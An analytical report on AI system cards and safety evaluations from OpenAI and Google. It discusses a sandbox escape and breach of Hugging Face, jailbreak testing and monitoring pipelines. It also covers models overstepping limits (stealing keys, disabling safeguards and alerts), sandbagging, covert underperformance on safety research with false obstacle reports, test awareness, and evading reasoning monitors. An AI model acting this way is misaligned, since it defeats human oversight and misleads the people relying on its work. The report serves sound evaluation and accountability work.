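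Biology has no equally safe check, so testers still have to judge the text. SecureBio tested whether Astra, with its safeguards on, refused the right requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio had noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the answers a model does give can differ a good deal in risk, so the 17.1% that Astra failed to refuse could include both trivial and serious lapses.

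A jailbroken model's score does not show what the attacker could have done without that model. Suppose it solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks, and a free model that anyone can download solves 50. If those 50 are among the 60, breaking the safeguards gains the attacker ten tasks. Reporting only the 60 would make the jailbreak look much more useful than it was. Testers could easily make this comparison by running the same tasks on freely available models, but only an uplift trial, like the one for Claude Opus 4, can measure how much a model helps people.

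The objection has less force when red-teamers are testing safeguards. The laboratory has already decided from other evidence that the model's help is dangerous, so the red team only needs to find out whether an attacker can get it. Asking them to prove the danger again would make every test slower and more expensive. But this defence depends on the capability assessment being right. OpenAI's High rating in biology was a precaution, so a successful biology jailbreak shows only that someone could get help that OpenAI thinks might be dangerous.

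### Lost resistance in GPT-6.2

OpenAI's next major release lost some of Astra's gains. In a passage of the GPT-6.2 card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says it observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz praises the company for reporting this plainly and calls the adjustment a partial fix.

Adjusting the boundary presumably makes the models refuse a wider range of requests. That is a reasonable way to reduce risk shortly before a release, but it does not fix the underlying weakness, because an attack that got past the old boundary may also get past the new one. When OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, it argued that a model has not gained useful robustness if it is harder to attack because it does less. The extra refusals mainly affect people with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects, such as vaccine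 researchers.

The regressions also show why a laboratory has to repeat its attacks on every model. Further training can unintentionally weaken a defence that worked in the previous version. Rerunning old jailbreaks is a good way to detect this, but it cannot detect every loss. In its DNA-order test, SecureBio apparently got help from an early GPT-6.2 Astra without a jailbreak, so regression tests made up only of past jailbreaks could have missed the problem.

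## What the GPT-6 Astra card discloses about monitoring and misbehaviour

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's models caused harm that nobody had asked for while taking a cyber test in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have had no route to the outside world. Because OpenAI was relying on that isolation, it ran the models without their usual safeguards. They used a software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The incident centred on very hard problems from ExploitGym, one of the cyber benchmarks in the Astra card.

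The models were still trying to complete a task, and no criminal had instructed them. Laboratories call this misalignment, which means a model acts in ways its developers or users did not intend. Capability tests show what a model can do when told to, so they don't measure misalignment, which concerns what a model tends to do when left to choose.

Before July, OpenAI was already grading misaligned actions by severity and sorting them into six categories in its system cards. For GPT-5.6, it also measured how often the model reasoned about how OpenAI would grade or monitor it. For Astra, OpenAI tracks 11 categories. It also wrote new tests based partly on the incident, and a model must now pass some alignment tests before employees can use it widely.

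Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also describes OpenAI's expanded monitoring system. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the work. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after the first suspicious activity even if OpenAI meets both targets. The system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

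OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the models left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system knowing what had happened in July, so the replay is weaker evidence of how it would handle other kinds of incidents.

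### Deployment simulation

To estimate how often Astra would misbehave in ordinary work, OpenAI used a method it calls deployment simulation. The company took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, removed the original model's final turn from each and had Astra continue from that point. Another language model simulated the results of tool calls, such as commands and file searches, and could run code in a rebuilt copy of the employee's workspace. A monitor then graded Astra's final turn from 0 to 4. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

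Most misaligned behaviour is low severity, such as claiming more success than the work justifies. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off a monitoring system. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

| Severity of the flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
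|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3 or above | 73 flags (0.135%) | 34 flags (0.063%) |
| 4 | None | None |

Both models did the same number of tasks, so the reduction depends only on the two counts:

(73 − 34) / 73 = 39 / 73 ≈ 53%.

The counts are small, so "roughly half" is an approximation. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%. Chance alone almost certainly doesn't explain why Astra received fewer serious flags.

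The remaining rate of serious flags is about one in 1,600 tasks. That is low for a single user, but a company that gave Astra a million such tasks would expect about 630. In one case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that stopped unreviewed code from going live, because the employee had asked for an emergency change. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to overeagerness and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys.

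### What the monitor may miss

The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from the monitor detecting a smaller share of misbehaviour.

Let *r*ₛ be the share of Sol's serious misbehaviour that the monitor catches and *r*ₐ the share of Astra's. Ignoring false alarms, the true ratio of Astra's misbehaviour to Sol's is

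(34 / *r*ₐ) / (73 / *r*ₛ).

If the monitor is equally good with both models, the ratio is 0.47. The improvement disappears if *r*ₐ is 47% of *r*ₛ, for example if the monitor detects 80% of Sol's cases and 37% of Astra's. A drop that large seems unlikely for severity 3, because many of these acts are visible in what the model does, whatever it writes beforehand. It is more plausible for subtle faults, such as an experiment that the model does badly without saying so.

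False alarms would have the opposite effect. If ten of the flags for each model were mistaken, the true counts would be 24 and 63, and the reduction would be 62%.

The simulation also covers only the final turn of each conversation, so it could miss problems that build up over several turns. The simulated tools were fairly realistic but not perfect. When OpenAI showed a judge model the original work alongside Astra's simulated work and asked which was real, the judge chose the simulated work 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

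OpenAI's employees also differ from typical customers. They write a lot of software, know the models well, and often work with internal systems that an outside user would never touch. Customers may give vaguer instructions, or connect the model to a bank account or a customer database. OpenAI presents the result mainly as evidence about use inside the company. Its *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, adds that findings from internal work may not generalise to other settings.

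### Tests of respecting limits

Serious misbehaviour is too rare in ordinary work to study easily, so OpenAI also built situations designed to lead a model to exceed its limits. The table gives the share of runs each model failed, usually measured at the highest reasoning effort.

| Situation | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very hard cyber problem with off-limits systems nearby | Attacking those systems | 55.4% | 0% |
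| A warning or access error during office work | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A second model has refused permission for a command | Trying the command again or bypassing the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| A message board with improper instructions from other agents | Following them | 52% | 0% |
| Ambiguous tasks in workplace software | Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |

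The test with off-limits systems most closely resembles the July incident. OpenAI chose the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer in a system outside the assigned target. Attacking that system was much easier than solving the problem, and nothing explicitly forbade it. Sol attacked it in more than half of its runs. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of its runs.

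OpenAI wrote this test after the incident and says it did not create similar training exercises, though Astra's training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. OpenAI wrote the tests with warnings and refused commands after Astra had finished training. The results are therefore some evidence that what Astra learned carries over to new situations, which a test resembling the training material could not have shown.

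If a test finds no failures in 500 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, with 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to the situation tested. OpenAI makes a similar point about the planted systems, of which there were only two.

Astra's 19% on warnings, almost one run in five, is a large improvement. Most of these cases had low stakes, and OpenAI ran them without the finished product's safeguards, which would have stopped many of the attempts. A model that works around access errors this often still needs supervision if the restriction behind the error protects something valuable.

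The workplace result also needs adjusting for normal customer use, in which Astra receives by default a policy that tells it when to stop and ask for approval. With the policy, Sol's failure rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%, so Astra's advantage shrank from more than fivefold to less than threefold. The policy did not improve Astra's handling of private data, where the rate of improper disclosure was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

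### The UK institute's simulation

AISI found behaviour that seems hard to reconcile with the 0%. It put Astra in simulated cyber challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the challenge and attacked simulated targets on the internet. The attacks included attempts to insert malicious code into unrelated open-source software. Other language models simulated every tool response, so no real system was at risk.

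When AISI's instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500, or 0.4%. The true rate with the explicit rule is probably between 0.1% and 1.4%, by the interval formula used earlier for the cyber ranges.

The two sets of results can both be right because they concern different kinds of misbehaviour. In OpenAI's test, the forbidden system was part of the test's own machinery, and attacking it was a recognisable way of cheating, which Astra's training had penalised. In AISI's simulation, the targets belonged to third parties, and a model could mistake its apparent internet access for permission to attack them. A model can learn not to cheat without also learning that internet access doesn't give it permission to attack other people's systems.

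The effect of the explicit rule supports this reading. It cut the rate about thirtyfold, so Astra can usually respect a stated boundary. Without the rule, in a subset of runs likely to produce such behaviour, Astra considered the scope of the task every time and often went ahead anyway. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, and in 27% it proceeded although it had received only automated replies. Telling users to write clear rules would help, but nobody can list every forbidden action in advance, and the July incident happened in an environment whose designers thought they had left no way out.

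A less worrying explanation is that Astra attacked because it believed the environment was simulated. It frequently considered this possibility and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the environment. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the 12% figure is weak evidence of how it would behave on real networks. AISI was still investigating this when the card came out. It also noted that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope, so a model's belief that nothing is real is a poor safeguard.

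The card gives no figure for Sol on this test, so only OpenAI's own tests support its claim that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

### When a model recognises the test

Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation is an example of evaluation awareness, which affects most of the results above. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, encountered the same problem. It tested a near-final version of Astra in six environments over three days, and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days.

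In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions after falsifying labels, it sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

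Apollo Research did not regard these low rates of misbehaviour, which look like a great improvement, as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the testing period was short and Astra showed awareness of being tested. Its reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo could compare this only with GPT-5.5 at the second-highest setting, where the figure was 27.7%.

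Suppose that a model recognises the test in a share *w* of runs and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves in a share *m* of all runs, its rate in the runs where it suspects nothing is

*m* / (1 − *w*).

With *m* at 0.17% and *w* at 50.6%, the corrected rate is 0.34%, which is double the measured figure but still very low. However, *w* counts only the runs in which the model wrote down its suspicion that it was being tested. If it silently recognised the test in 99% of runs, the corrected rate would be 17%. Nobody knows the true share, so Apollo has good reason to be cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz believes that Astra is often silently aware of being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published on thezvi, he reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor showed even more signs of awareness.

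This problem affects the deployment simulation less. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of those tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is only partial, because it can't exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test without showing it in its reasoning.

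Awareness of being tested can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model may be more willing to bypass an obstacle that it considers part of a puzzle. Astra's 19% on warnings and AISI's 12% could therefore be too pessimistic. The models that scored better in OpenAI's study generally behaved better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models even where the rates were wrong.

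OpenAI has since proposed that developers track how often models recognise tests during training and set levels at which they must stop and respond, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Developers can also make tests more realistic, but each generation of models gets better at spotting the inconsistencies that remain.

### Sandbagging and capability scores

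A model that recognises a dangerous-capability test could also deliberately do badly on it. To estimate the effect, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The same 15.9-point drop on TroubleshootingBench, one of the biology tests, would have taken Astra's raw score from 48.4% to 32.5%, below the 36.4% threshold, and OpenAI could have taken the deliberately low score as reassuring.

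OpenAI had asked Astra to underperform, so the experiment shows only that Astra can do this when asked. But OpenAI also concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. This hardly matters for the thresholds that Astra exceeded, since a model cannot fake knowledge it lacks, but it does matter for the low scores on which OpenAI bases its conclusion that Astra is not Critical in biology.

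One way to look for the problem is to go through records of the tests for signs that a model held back or behaved differently because it knew it was in a test. Anthropic checked 1,000 test transcripts in this way for Claude Opus 4.6. A sample of that size will usually expose a common habit but can miss a rare one. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a sign, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

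A larger sample would improve the odds, but no sample helps if the model leaves no sign in the transcript.

OpenAI's researchers later saw similar behaviour in real work. Astra was adding needless steps to safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its reasoning showed no obvious decision to do badly, and the monitors did not flag it. OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, with instructions that presented them as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version, according to an OpenAI report quoted on thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half.

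The researchers had no evidence that the lack of effort was strategic. One of them, Marcus Williams, suggested that Astra treats such tasks as suspicious, since they often involve deception or attacks, but avoids refusing openly. That seems more likely than a plan to hold back safety research. Either way, people relying on the work get slower research and are not told why. Before release, AISI had looked for unprompted sabotage of safety research and found none, but it may have been testing for more blatant acts than a general lack of effort.

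OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) places sandbagging and undermining safeguards among its research categories without thresholds. A bad result in either therefore cannot raise a model's rating, even if it casts serious doubt on the tests that determine the rating.

### OpenAI's account of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, the day after releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI described its whole system of controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The system has four layers: the model's own alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had shown that it could not rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

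During training, OpenAI depends heavily on containment and no longer gives its leading models live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that OpenAI relies more on alignment, blocking and live monitoring once employees start using a model, because they can let it reach the wider internet and company messages and code. With Astra, OpenAI had already extended misalignment monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools. It regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional one.

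In a second incident, on September 20, a research model in training exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The September detection is better evidence of how well the monitoring works than the replay of the July incident, because nobody knew in advance what the system would have to detect.

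The Control Room system can now stop further output from a research task within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. Most of the delay in September came before anyone could have given that instruction, so faster detection would probably save more time than reducing those 35 seconds.

The same incident showed that the containment still had gaps two months after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging and authentication. When it had AI agents attack the services behind these connections, the agents found weaknesses in almost every service, according to Business Standard. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened the network restrictions before resuming training in October.

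Several imperfect layers can still give good protection if they fail for different reasons. A sandbox that fails once in 20 escape attempts and a monitor that misses one escape in 10 would then together let through one attempt in 200. But if the attempts most likely to defeat the sandbox are also the hardest to detect, as many as one in 20 could get through. OpenAI reports too few incidents to show which case is closer to the truth.

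In the Astra card, OpenAI promises not to accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. OpenAI doesn't say where the limit is, so outsiders cannot tell how close a new model comes to it.

OpenAI has begun to disclose more about individual failures. In September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In one case, an agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as covering them. The reports are voluntary, and OpenAI chooses which cases to include. California's attorney general, who has sued the company, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement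 with four firms*. OpenAI's six reports and the 80 alleged incidents may be counts of quite different things. ITPro also describes agreements under which METR will work inside OpenAI to assess the monitoring of its largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo Research will examine whether the safeguards would detect a model covertly working against its developers.

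## Google's reports from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, and what the law requires

OpenAI decides which cases of misbehaviour to report, and in early 2025 laboratories had nearly as much freedom over the whole system card, including whether to publish one. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without publishing a system card.

Google had promised the US government, and then other governments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, that it would disclose what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson said that the documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro were "forthcoming", but a week later Google had still not published them, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025).

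The card that eventually appeared was six pages long. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reported that Kevin Bankston, a senior adviser on AI, found its safety information "meager". Google denied breaking any commitment and said a fuller technical report would follow once the final version of the model family was fully available.

That answer treats a public preview as less than a release. The distinction makes sense for a software company that is still fixing bugs, but much less sense for dangerous capabilities, because someone who wants help with a weapon can get it from a preview. Google also said it had finished its safety tests before the preview. If so, it could have published at least a summary on the first day. Outsiders had no way to tell whether it had done the tests.

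In August 2025 a group of British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in a letter quoted in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They also complained that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as AISI had taken part in the testing. Google replied that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

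### From six pages to 217

| Model | Safety documents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six-page model card, with a fuller technical report promised for later | Weeks after the public preview |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Model card and a separate report on severe risks | With the release, in November 2025 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report | October 2026, after a limited release that began on 30 September |

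Google's practice improved quickly. A comment on thezvi gave the company credit for releasing a card and safety results together with Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; AI research; harmful manipulation; and, in an exploratory way, misalignment.

Google now puts full results in its safety reports and summaries in its model cards, as Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* explains. This is convenient for most readers, but somebody who reads only the card can learn very little. Argon's card states that the red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", according to thezvi. Because the card doesn't give the thresholds, a reader learns only that Google considered the results good enough to launch.

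### Critical and tracked capability levels

Google's version of a capability threshold is the critical capability level (CCL). A model at a CCL could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post on its framework that it updated on 17 April 2026, introduced a second kind, the tracked capability level (TCL), for some risk areas.

A tracked level is lower than a critical one. When a model reaches a tracked level, Google has to assess the risk and respond in proportion (frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*). In the invented case of the electrical substation, the critical level might be a model that can replace the missing engineer. A tracked level might be a model that can explain most of the equipment but still needs someone on site who knows what to look for.

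The additional level addresses a weakness of having only one threshold, which gives a laboratory no formal reason to act until a model is close to it. By then the tests may already have saturated. But the word "proportionate" lets Google decide how to respond, so a tracked level commits it to paying attention more than to taking any specific action.

Version 3.1 of the framework also raised the standard for protecting models that could be misused. The new standard, which Google calls Security Level 2+, starts from the second level of the research organisation RAND's scale and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

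### What Google could not rule out for Argon

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate chapters for each kind of misuse and for loss of control, Google's heading for models that escape human oversight or automate AI research. Google found a significant increase in capability over earlier Gemini models. The table lists Google's conclusions for each area and roughly how many pages the report spends on it.

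| Area | Google's conclusion about Argon without safeguards | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Cannot rule out that it is approaching the first critical level, significant help to people planning high-impact attacks | 7 |
| Biology | Cannot rule out that it is approaching the first critical level, information that could contribute to severe harm | 12 |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Cannot rule out that it is approaching the tracked level, an ability to undermine or evade human oversight | 11, shared with other loss-of-control levels |
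| Harmful manipulation | Not among the levels that Google says it cannot rule out | 15 |
| AI research | No significant end-to-end acceleration; some components automated, with people still involved | 5, for the overall assessment |

Google hedges twice when it writes "cannot rule out approaching." When OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level in Astra, it meant the model might already have reached that level. Google's phrase could also describe a model that is certainly below the level but getting closer to it. The wording may reflect caution, because Google says it responded with new safeguards before establishing that Argon had crossed any level. It is also even vaguer about Argon's capabilities than a plain "cannot rule out" would be.

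The three statements also differ in seriousness. The ones on cyber and biology concern critical levels, while the one on stealth concerns a tracked level, which Google created to catch problems earlier.

**Cyber.** Google trained Argon to find, verify and repair software flaws. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports Google's claim that the model found a flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, which exposed personal information and which other leading models had missed. Such a model can presumably help attackers too, so Google restricted early access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. It gave Argon first to trusted defenders in a programme called Fairwind. Google also took part in a voluntary process that lets the US government see models before release.

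**Biology.** The level is about information, so it doesn't require evidence that a novice could complete the laboratory work. That makes it easier to test than a threshold defined by what people achieve. The Boston trial by Hong and colleagues shows how much the two kinds of measure can differ. Google also examined whether Argon recognised the biology tests or deliberately underperformed on them.

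**Stealth.** In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people are watching it, and enough stealth to get past them. They tested for stealth with five tasks and for situational awareness with eleven, and the models of the time did not have enough of either. The argument no longer holds once a model has both abilities, and Google no longer claims that the tracked level is clearly out of reach for Argon.

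thezvi reports that people can follow Argon's written reasoning by default, but that when Argon has an incentive to hide something, it can often evade a monitor that reads this reasoning. Doing so makes it worse at hard tasks, so a monitor can still find evidence of a harmful plan if the plan is difficult enough that the model has to work through it in writing. This protection covers only hard tasks, and it shrinks as models learn to do more without written reasoning. Google says it avoids training Argon against its monitors because a model trained that way could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly.

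Argon also recognises tests much more often than its predecessors. In one case it reasoned that if it hijacked a compiler, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It did not hijack the compiler, but its stated reason was that people would find out, so the example is poor evidence of what it would do if it expected to go undetected.

**AI research.** Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, but METR concluded a few weeks later that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9 times and that AI caused most of the speedup. The two companies may really differ, or the findings may rest on different measures. "End-to-end" is a demanding standard, and a company could fail to meet it even if its individual researchers worked much faster. Google's finding relies partly on an internal record of progress that outsiders cannot see.

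### Measuring harmful manipulation

Google has a manipulation level, and OpenAI and Anthropic have no equivalent. It concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm, so it may not cover a model that writes propaganda for other people to post.

The tests behind the level need human participants, as uplift trials do. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India who talked to an AI model about public policy, finance or health. They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and, separately, whether the participants' beliefs or behaviour changed. The model behaved manipulatively when the researchers prompted it to, and it was able to shift both beliefs and behaviour in the experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) describes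 these evaluations as the foundation for its tests of Gemini 3 Pro and other models.

Measuring tactics and effects separately is a good decision, because one model might constantly flatter, pressure and frighten people without persuading anyone, while another might change many minds with a calm, selective account of the facts that contains no tactic a grader would flag. A test that counted only tactics would give the second model the better result.

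The sample sounds enormous, but the design divides it many ways. If the researchers had spread the participants evenly over the nine combinations of topic and country, each combination would have about 1,120 people. Suppose half of them talk to the model and half do not, and 30% of the second half change their minds anyway. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 560) ≈ 0.027,

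or 2.7 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times as large, which is nearly eight points. Pooling all nine combinations brings this down to about two and a half points, at the price of hiding any difference between, say, Indian finance and British health policy.

Small effects matter more here than in biology. A model that changes the decisions of 3% of people would look weak in a laboratory, but over ten million conversations it would change 300,000 decisions. Whether that is a severe harm depends on the decisions, and no ethics board would let researchers test ones that could ruin someone. Participants also know they are in an experiment, which may make them more suspicious than ordinary users, or more willing to go along because little is at stake. Loyalty to their own side, old habits and friends' opinions have little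 chance to bring them back to their earlier views within a single study. It isn't clear which way these differences bias the results.

In an outside test, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*) checked whether leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro, would agree to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any persuasion request without a jailbreak.

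This does not show that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than its rivals, and Google's studies don't show that it would refuse. A model's willingness to manipulate matters less while a laboratory can rely on the model being below the manipulation level. If a later model reaches that level, refusal becomes the main safeguard, and this evidence suggests Google had the most work to do on refusals.

### The complaint about Argon's scores

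Mowshowitz welcomed the length of the Argon report but found it frustrating to read. He often could not tell what a score meant, and he thought Google had picked, for each comparison, whichever of two older models Argon beat. His clearest example was sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

The first complaint resembles the one Stein-Perlman made about Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology results, but Argon's report has sections on threat models, outside testing and conclusions for each kind of misuse, and it also discusses elicitation. Its omissions are often smaller, such as a threshold or a comparison score. For example, Google says in its summary that Argon resisted prompt injections "in most test scenarios", which could mean 51% of attacks or 99.8%.

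Google did not give the most detail where its decision was closest. It spent about 11 pages assessing Argon against its exploratory manipulation level, which it can rule out, and about two assessing it against the critical cyber level, which it cannot. This may be because manipulation studies take a lot of explaining and Google has to withhold more detail about cyber capabilities.

According to thezvi, the summary compares Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro on forbidden content and with Gemini 3.8 Flash elsewhere. The switch may be innocent, since either model could reasonably be considered Argon's predecessor. In the list in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, is the latest earlier model in the larger Pro line, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September, is much newer but belongs to a smaller and cheaper line.

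The trouble is what happens when a company can pick after seeing the results. Imagine that Argon is no better than either model on some measure, and that the scores differ only by chance. It beats any one named rival half the time. It beats at least one of the two in two cases out of three, because it fails only when it comes last of three. Over six such measures, the chance of a clean sweep rises from

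(1/2)⁶ ≈ 1.6% to (2/3)⁶ ≈ 8.8%.

So selective comparison could make a mixed record look like steady progress, though it could not account for improvements as large as the drop of more than two-thirds in hallucinations (invented facts) that Google reports. If Google added two columns giving both older models' scores for every result, readers could see whether progress was steady.

### Cards that cover a related model

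A laboratory can also publish a system card on time but leave out the model people are worried about. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026, critics objected that OpenAI had not safety-tested the model and that the system card covered a related one.

There is a reasonable argument for doing this. OpenAI's Pro versions generally spend more computing time on each answer, so most of what is true of the ordinary version, including its training to refuse harmful requests, should carry over. Laboratories release many variants, and fully testing each one would be slow and mostly uninformative. Anthropic reasons similarly when it skips uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier.

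But extra computing time is a standard form of elicitation. Suppose that the ordinary version solves 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the Pro version in effect makes four independent attempts and recognises a correct one when it sees it. It would then solve

1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%.

This is the most favourable case for the Pro version, since models often fail to recognise their best answer. It still shows that a score for the weaker setting can't be treated as an upper limit for the stronger one. OpenAI could avoid the problem by testing the related model with at least as much computing time as the Pro version uses, and by saying so in the card.

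Google has handled the same situation differently at least once. It lists a separate card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer on reasoning, and dates it about five weeks after the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, however, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the architecture and training data. That seems fine, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro and those facts are the same. Doing the same for dangerous-capability test results would be harder to defend, because those are the facts most likely to have changed.

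### What outsiders can check

How much an outside tester can establish depends on what the laboratory lets them see.

| Access | Example | What the tester can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | FAR.AI's attacks on four companies' models | How easily ordinary users can get past the safeguards |
| A version with fewer refusals or safeguards | SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra | The model's underlying ability |
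| The model's reasoning or the safeguards' internal rules | Apollo Research and AISI on OpenAI's models | Whether the model knows it is in a test, and why an attack fails |
| Staff and internal records | METR's investigation at Anthropic | Whether the company's account of its own work is right |

Testers with only the first kind of access can work whenever they like and publish what they like. They can also find problems the laboratory missed. For example, GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent* reports that agents in a test by Trajectory Labs tried to break into Epoch AI's servers after Argon's release, although Epoch AI had not independently confirmed that the agents ran on Argon. But these testers can't measure a dangerous ability that the safeguards block.

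The other kinds of access require the company's permission and are usually brief. Apollo had three days with Astra. Testers who want to be invited back have some reason to soften their criticism, and those who need the company's approval to publish cannot warn anyone without it. AISI and SecureBio have published their own reports on OpenAI's models, so readers can compare them with the company's summaries. The public learned of AISI's part in testing Gemini 2.5 from a Google spokesperson, months after the model's release. Google's report on Argon has about a page each on the outside testing in biology, cyber and manipulation.

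Several organisations rate the disclosures, and their ratings measure different things. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) noted that Google's tests of deceptive behaviour were highly detailed and open for others to use, but covered only what models could do, not what they tended to do. The Argon report adds an assessment of what the model tends to do, so this criticism is now much weaker.

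Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, by contrast, covers all of model development. Google scored zero both for disclosing what it pays for licensed data and for naming the main sources of new data written by people. A company could publish excellent biology tests and still do badly on questions like these, so both kinds of rating are useful and neither is a substitute for the other.

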